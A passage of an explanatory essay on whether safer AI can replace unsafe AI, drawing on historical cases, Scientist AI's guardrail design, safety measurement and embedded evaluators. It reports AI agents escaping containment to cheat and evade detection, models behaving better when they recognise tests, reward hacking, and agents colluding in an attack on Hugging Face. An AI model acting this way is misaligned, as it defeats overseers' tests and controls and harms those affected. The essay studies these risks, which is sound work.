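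Korzekwa's main doubt about the cases is whether any individual or company was tempted to go ahead. The benefits of a cooler planet would be spread over billions of people, and a drug company could not have collected most of the value of an earlier vaccine. In the adoption condition, k was large for society but perhaps small for each company that held back. AI developers expect to keep much more of what their models earn, so they would give up more by refusing.

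Institutions also supported the norms. Nuclear regulators tend to be cautious because they are blamed much more for approving a dangerous reactor than for blocking a safe one. AI has no regulator with the same power to refuse. The taboo on geoengineering took hold while research was at an early stage, whereas AI is already a large field in which many people have invested their careers. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant under construction, but they may find it hard to tell whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or updating a search engine.

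Persuading AI developers might not be enough even if it worked as well as opposition to nuclear power did. Opponents of nuclear power greatly reduced the number of reactors, and for anyone worried about nuclear waste, each reduction is a gain. But if a single AI system could cause a global disaster, persuading most developers to hold back would still leave the danger from any that didn't.

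## Where does the comparison with AI fail?

Kerosene gave whale oil buyers the light they wanted without killing whales. But people who buy AI agents want a system that can work through a long task by itself, and that ability also let agents break into other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026. A substitute without that ability would lack much of what customers are paying for.

AI's dangers may also be harder to detect than those in the historical cases, the last few unsafe systems could do more harm, and there may be less time to replace them. Each of these points has a reasonable reply, though some replies depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

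### Buyers want the dangerous part

A *tool AI* gives people information and leaves them to act on it, while an *agent AI* acts. A map app that suggests a route is a tool, and a self-driving car is an agent. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in the early 2010s that advanced AI could be both useful and much safer as a tool. A program that works out the best plan and displays it has no reason to trick anyone into following it.

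The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen disagreed in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016. Branwen expects agents to be more useful and more intelligent than tools.

Agents are more useful than tools partly because people slow the machine down. Suppose an AI system needs an hour to do a piece of work and a person needs another hour to check it. The tool takes two hours, and an agent that skips the check takes one. If engineers make the AI ten times faster, the tool takes 66 minutes and the agent takes 6, so the tool now takes eleven times as long as the agent, up from twice as long. In the adoption condition, k grows every time the AI improves, whereas the cost gap for solar panels shrank.

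Human checking may also become less valuable. In "advanced chess", people play with a computer's help. At first the players improved on the computer's choices, but from about 2007 they increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Branwen's second argument is that acting helps a system learn. A program that learns to recognise animals from 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat will answer "dog" every time, but a program that can choose its own data can request more photographs of cats. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves. It became better than any human only after playing against itself, when it could try positions that no person had recorded. And an agent can always choose not to act, so in principle it can do anything that a tool can.

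Customers have mostly proved Branwen right about usefulness. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says companies build agents because users want them and it makes business sense. It adds that developers can't get docile tools just by wanting them, because training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent.

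The argument about intelligence is less convincing. Language models gained most of their general knowledge by predicting existing text, which requires no action, although developers now add a lot of trial-and-error training. Go also gives a program a clear result to learn from, unlike most questions people want answered. The two kinds of AI may specialise, with a very large predictor supplying the knowledge and a smaller agent deciding how to use it.

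The claim that an agent can always hold back also assumes that it has learned when it should. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to evade detection. Branwen accepts that laws or fear of a disaster could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but thinks "the pressure will always be there".

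### An AI that only predicts

Bengio is trying to build something close to what Karnofsky described. He and several colleagues proposed the system, *Scientist AI*, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would have no goals of its own and would only estimate how likely statements are to be true.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the design and a partial proof that it would be safe. They trace dangerous goals to the way developers train today's models. A model that imitates human writing may also pick up human drives, such as the wish to survive. Training on human feedback then rewards the model for how its answers affect the people who rate them, which gives it an incentive to influence people. If they are right, human feedback adds to the danger, even though it is one of the cheapest safety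 methods yet found and the one that users liked best.

Scientist AI would avoid both problems. Before training, another program would relabel most sentences as statements by a particular source. For example, "the drug is safe" in a press release would become "the company wrote that the drug is safe". The system would separately estimate the probability that the drug is safe. It could then learn from dishonest text without learning to lie. Its training would reward it for explaining a fixed set of data, and never for what happened after somebody acted on its predictions.

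A guardrail would use these predictions to decide which answers to release. For each one, the system would estimate the chance p of a specified harm if it answered and if it stayed silent. It would compare the two using the odds, p/(1 − p):

increase in risk = ln(odds if it answers) − ln(odds if it stays silent)

The system would withhold the answer if the increase reached a threshold α. If answering raised the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, the increase would be about 0.69, so with α set at 0.5 the system would withhold the answer.

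Training might still accidentally produce a predictor that hid risks from its own guardrail. The main theorem limits the chance of this:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If we group untrained predictors by how well they fit the data, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

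Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider would require many mistakes in the same direction. In their example, a predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot would have to make 100 misjudgments with each of 100 users. If the mistakes were independent and each had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 happening would be 1 in 10^20,000. They offer this number only to give a sense of scale. One fault could cause many of the mistakes, and nobody can calculate R or C directly. Testers could disprove the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find any would not prove it.

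The argument also does not cover honest mistakes, people who misuse an honest predictor, or the safety of agents that use such a predictor. Bengio and colleagues specify what the relabelling program must do but do not provide a finished method, and they leave most testing to future work.

Scientist AI is therefore not yet ready to compete with other AI systems. In June 2025, Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it, with $40 million from donors. In September 2026, the Canadian and German governments backed LawZero with C$300 million, which will help pay for a Berlin office and computing power in Canada (Riehl, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), an enthusiastic account of the project.

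Scientist AI will first monitor other companies' systems, such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and block actions that look too risky. Buyers could then keep their agents, which makes Scientist AI much easier to sell. But it also means that, at least at first, Scientist AI will filter the dangerous product instead of replacing it. Companies will want to know how many harmless actions it blocks and how much computing it needs, and LawZero can't measure either properly until it has a working product.

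### How would a buyer know?

Householders could smell the difference between whale oil and kerosene, but a company choosing an AI agent can't easily tell whether it is safe or only looks safe. That difficulty can ruin the market for safe agents.

The economist George Akerlof explained why in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), a paper about used cars. Only sellers know how good their cars are. Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of 80, only owners who value their cars at less than 80 will sell. The average car on offer is then worth 40 to its owner and 60 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 80 for it. At a price of 60, the owners of the better cars won't sell, and the average car on offer is worth only 45 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than the price, so nobody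 trades, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

Careful AI developers could face the same problem. Suppose customers would pay 15 extra for a system they knew was safe, and making it safe costs 10. If customers could see the difference, b would be larger than k and developers would switch. But if only half of the systems advertised as safe really are, customers will pay 7.5 extra, and a careful developer loses 2.5 on every sale. As careful developers give up, fewer of the remaining claims are true, and customers will pay even less. Akerlof noted that guarantees can rescue a market like this. They would help with ordinary faults in AI, but a guarantee against catastrophe is worth little if the catastrophe would bankrupt the company that gave it.

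Safety tests could give buyers the information they need, but many mostly measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined results from ordinary ability tests into a single capability score for each of many language models, then checked how closely the models' safety scores followed it. Scores for truthfulness and moral knowledge rose closely with general ability, so a developer could report progress on safety just by training a more capable model. Resistance to jailbreaks did not rise in this way, and more capable models did worse on a test that penalises them for knowing things useful for making weapons.

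This is partly good news, because ordinary competition will supply some kinds of safety without anyone paying extra. But a high average score may come entirely from those kinds.

In 2026 there was still no broadly accepted standard for comparing the safety of different companies' models, according to Ulurmak and Kurban's review of 373 studies. They also cite a review of 445 articles about AI benchmarks, which found that only 16% of the articles gave margins of error or used statistical tests when comparing results.

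Models can also recognise when they are being tested. In 2025 OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research trained OpenAI's model o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and experiments confirmed that they misbehaved less when they thought so. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

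White phosphorus was just as poisonous during an inspection, but an AI system could behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose a system would misbehave in 10% of real situations, but it recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in them. Testers would see it misbehave in 1% of tests. If its successor would misbehave just as often in real situations but recognises 99% of tests, they would see 0.1%, and the developer could sincerely report a tenfold improvement that had not occurred in real use.

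### Better measurement as an answer

Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, accepts that measurements of AI behaviour are poor and sees this as a reason to develop better ones. His essay, which took cheap wind and solar power as its model, is mostly about measurement.

The essay addresses people with technical skills who want AI to go well. Steinhardt thinks politics already has many people who are better at it, and that technical people could do more by building things that change what everyone knows and how hard it is to act on that knowledge.

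Methane is the main example of how better measurement helps regulation. Oil and gas companies leaked huge amounts of methane until infrared imaging made individual leaks visible from space. Operators now repair major leaks within days of detection, and the European Union used the technology to set standards for imported fuel. Car makers faced fuel-economy rules only after engineers had built a machine that imitates road resistance, which let regulators run the same test on every car. Continuous measurement of factory emissions made it possible to trade pollution permits. In food safety, genetic sequencing of bacteria lets officials trace an outbreak to its source and order a recall.

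Steinhardt's other mechanism is lower cost. Subsidised milk depots showed that people would buy pasteurised milk. Commercial dairies then invested in pasteurisation and made it cheaper, and governments later made it compulsory.

AI companies already compete on public rankings of their models, so Steinhardt expects good public measures of behaviour to influence them too. Laws in Europe and California call for developers to test their models, but they largely decide how. Tests that anybody could repeat would make those laws easier to enforce. Careful testing is also expensive. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, often spends months of staff time on a single set of tests. Transluce sells software that speeds up this work, so Steinhardt has an interest in the argument. Steinhardt says the software's costs have fallen with use, much as the cost of solar panels did.

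Companies also refuse outsiders access because they want to protect their secrets. Steinhardt thinks technology can reduce this conflict too. An auditor could run tests inside a sealed computer without being able to copy the model, or a company could use cryptography to prove a claim about its training without revealing the details.

Measurement is a good answer to the market for lemons, because buyers who can see quality will pay for it. It works less well when the harm falls on people other than the buyer. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide in the air continuously since 1958, yet emissions kept rising for decades. Measurement doesn't give anyone a reason to act unless customers, voters or regulators respond to it.

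Unlike a methane leak, an AI model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being monitored. Cars are a closer comparison. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the discrepancy by fitting portable equipment to cars and driving them. The equivalent for AI is to monitor models while they do real work, much of which happens inside the companies that build them.

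### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, developers began giving some outsiders internal access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees much the same access as its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions.

According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies how AI models work internally. The rules cover disputes, conflicts of interest, conversations with OpenAI's employees and delays before publication.

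Steinhardt's own organisation, Transluce, is therefore testing Steinhardt's argument. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI's offices and examine whether the company's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly).

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo Research's plan to send six people to OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will look at whether training encourages this, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens while OpenAI's staff are using the models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice. Checking what happens during staff use is the most useful of these for catching a model that behaves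 well only in tests. OpenAI also agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the limits on its work, so readers will have some idea of what it couldn't check.

Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz is glad that it exists "when no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything" and thinks the four organisations are good choices. But the organisations don't have the employee-level access that Altman pledged. OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

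The episode is fairly good evidence for Amodei's idea of a race to the top, since OpenAI made its promise in response to Anthropic's. It also shows that a rival may copy the promise more fully than the practice. For buyers, the main weakness is that an assessment lasting six weeks or four months can go out of date when the next model appears. The companies that most need assessors may also refuse them altogether.

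### What if 5% stay unsafe?

A campaign that ended 95% of whaling would have saved roughly 95% of the whales that whalers were killing. The danger from AI may not fall in proportion to the amount of unsafe development, because a single catastrophe could do permanent damage.

Suppose people are using 1,000 AI systems, and developers have made 950 of them perfectly safe. Each of the other 50 has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. If they fail independently, the chance that none of them does so is 0.99^50, or about 61%, and

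yearly risk = 1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

| Unsafe systems | Risk in one year (%) | Risk over ten years (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Over 99.9 | Over 99.9 |
| 200 | 87 | Over 99.9 |
| 50 | 39 | 99 |
| 10 | 10 | 63 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |

Replacing 95% of the systems still cuts the expected number of catastrophes from 10 a year to one every two years. But to get the yearly risk down to 1%, developers would have to replace 999 of the 1,000.

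The 1% is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real figure for a single system. The last unsafe systems might well be worse than average, because their owners, like the Soviet whalers, are the people who have not responded to low costs or to arguments. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can also keep using it after its developer has released a safer one.

The assumption that systems fail independently is also doubtful, because many AI systems are copies of the same few models. If all 50 unsafe systems were copies that always failed together, the yearly risk of a catastrophe would be 1% instead of 39%. In a less extreme case, there is a 10% chance that the systems share a serious flaw and a 90% chance that they are harmless. If they share the flaw, each has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. Each system's risk is still 1% on average, but the chance of at least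 one catastrophe in a year is about 10%.

Shared flaws make a catastrophe less likely in this example, but they would also make it bigger because many systems would fail at once. When METR investigated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. The safe systems could also share a flaw. If the method that made them safe turned out not to work, the number of unsafe systems would rise from 50 to 1,000.

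The calculation also assumes that the 950 safe systems do nothing to stop the unsafe ones. They might find software weaknesses before an unsafe system exploited them, or notice an attack early and help people to stop it, and partial replacement could then be enough. If they stopped 90% of attempted catastrophes, each unsafe system's risk would fall to 0.1% a year and the total to about 5%. If they stopped 99%, the total would be about 0.5%.

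How well AI systems could defend us probably depends on the kind of attack. Defenders of computer networks would have far more computing power than the attackers and could look for weaknesses before them, although many organisations are slow to install fixes. An engineered virus would be harder to stop, because people would still have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine after AI had designed one. Scientist AI in its first form could do only part of this job, because it would guard only the agents whose owners chose to install it.

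Safe AI systems might let careful developers or governments restrain careless ones. Britain's naval patrols against other countries' slave ships are a partial precedent for this. But the same ability would be dangerous if the wrong people had it.

### Decades for brushes, months for models

Even the quickest historical substitutions took years, and the slowest took most of a century.

| Change | Period | Years |
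|---|---|---|
| From the first practical chimney brush to an effective British law | 1803–1875 | 72 |
| Solar panels, with fossil fuels still supplying four-fifths of the world's energy | 1958–2024 | 66 so far |
| From the founding of the London abolition committee to the ban on the British slave trade | 1787–1807 | 20 |
| From the French ban on white phosphorus matches to the American tax | 1897–1913 | 16 |
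| From identifying a CFC substitute to agreeing a complete phase-out | 1976–1990 | 14 |
| Whale products' fall from 69% to 18% of American sales of lighting and lubricating products | 1850–1860 | 10 |
| From the opening of Let's Encrypt to near-universal HTTPS in Chrome | 2015–2020 | 5 |
| Memory errors' fall from 76% to 24% of Android's security vulnerabilities | 2019–2024 | 5 |

AI changes much faster than lamps or chimneys did. In 2025 METR reported that the length of software tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they take people, had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, AI that can complete a one-hour task today would be followed in five years by AI that can complete a task of about 380 hours, or more than two months of full-time work. Moonshot released a substantially better model three or four months after its previous one. According to Amodei, progress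 sped up further in 2026 because AI was helping to build its successors.

A safety method that takes five years to spread could therefore arrive long after the systems it was designed for have gone out of use. Engineers who improved the chimney brush did not have this problem, because the chimneys stayed the same.

But the last two rows of the table suggest that software can change faster than physical goods, and AI developers can move faster still. A company that runs its models on its own computers can add a safeguard for every customer at once. OpenAI published its method of training with human feedback and released ChatGPT in the same year. Safeguards can also become cheaper without waiting for factories to be built. Anthropic cut the extra computing needed for its weapons filters by more than 95% in about a year, whereas solar electricity took fourteen years to become 90% cheaper.

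AI could also speed up safety research. It can already write tests, search for jailbreaks and read through the records of other models' work. Bengio and colleagues hope that Scientist AI would help with safety research too. How much difference this makes depends on the steps that AI can't do. If AI takes over a share a of the work and does it s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

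Suppose AI can take over 90% of the work of making models more capable but only 60% of the work of making them safe, and does that work ten times as fast as people. Capability research becomes about 5.3 times as fast and safety research about 2.2 times as fast. Making the AI a hundred times as fast as people raises these figures to 9.2 and 2.5, so safety research falls further behind.

There is some reason to fear that the shares do differ in this way. A researcher can run a test to see whether a model has become better at coding, but may have to study it closely to tell whether it has become more trustworthy, especially if it recognises tests. Some safety questions also depend on slow experiments in the physical world, such as the laboratory trial on biological weapons that Anthropic supported. And if researchers used an AI assistant, they would have to check its work, because it might have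 the faults they were studying.

Capability research could instead have the larger share of steps that AI can't speed up. Capability researchers often have to wait for training runs that take weeks and use a large part of a company's computers, while many safety experiments need only a finished model and a modest amount of computing. Nobody appears to have measured the two shares in a comparable way. If safety work turns out to have the larger share, faster AI research will not close the gap, and developers will need the extra months that proposals for pacing would give them.
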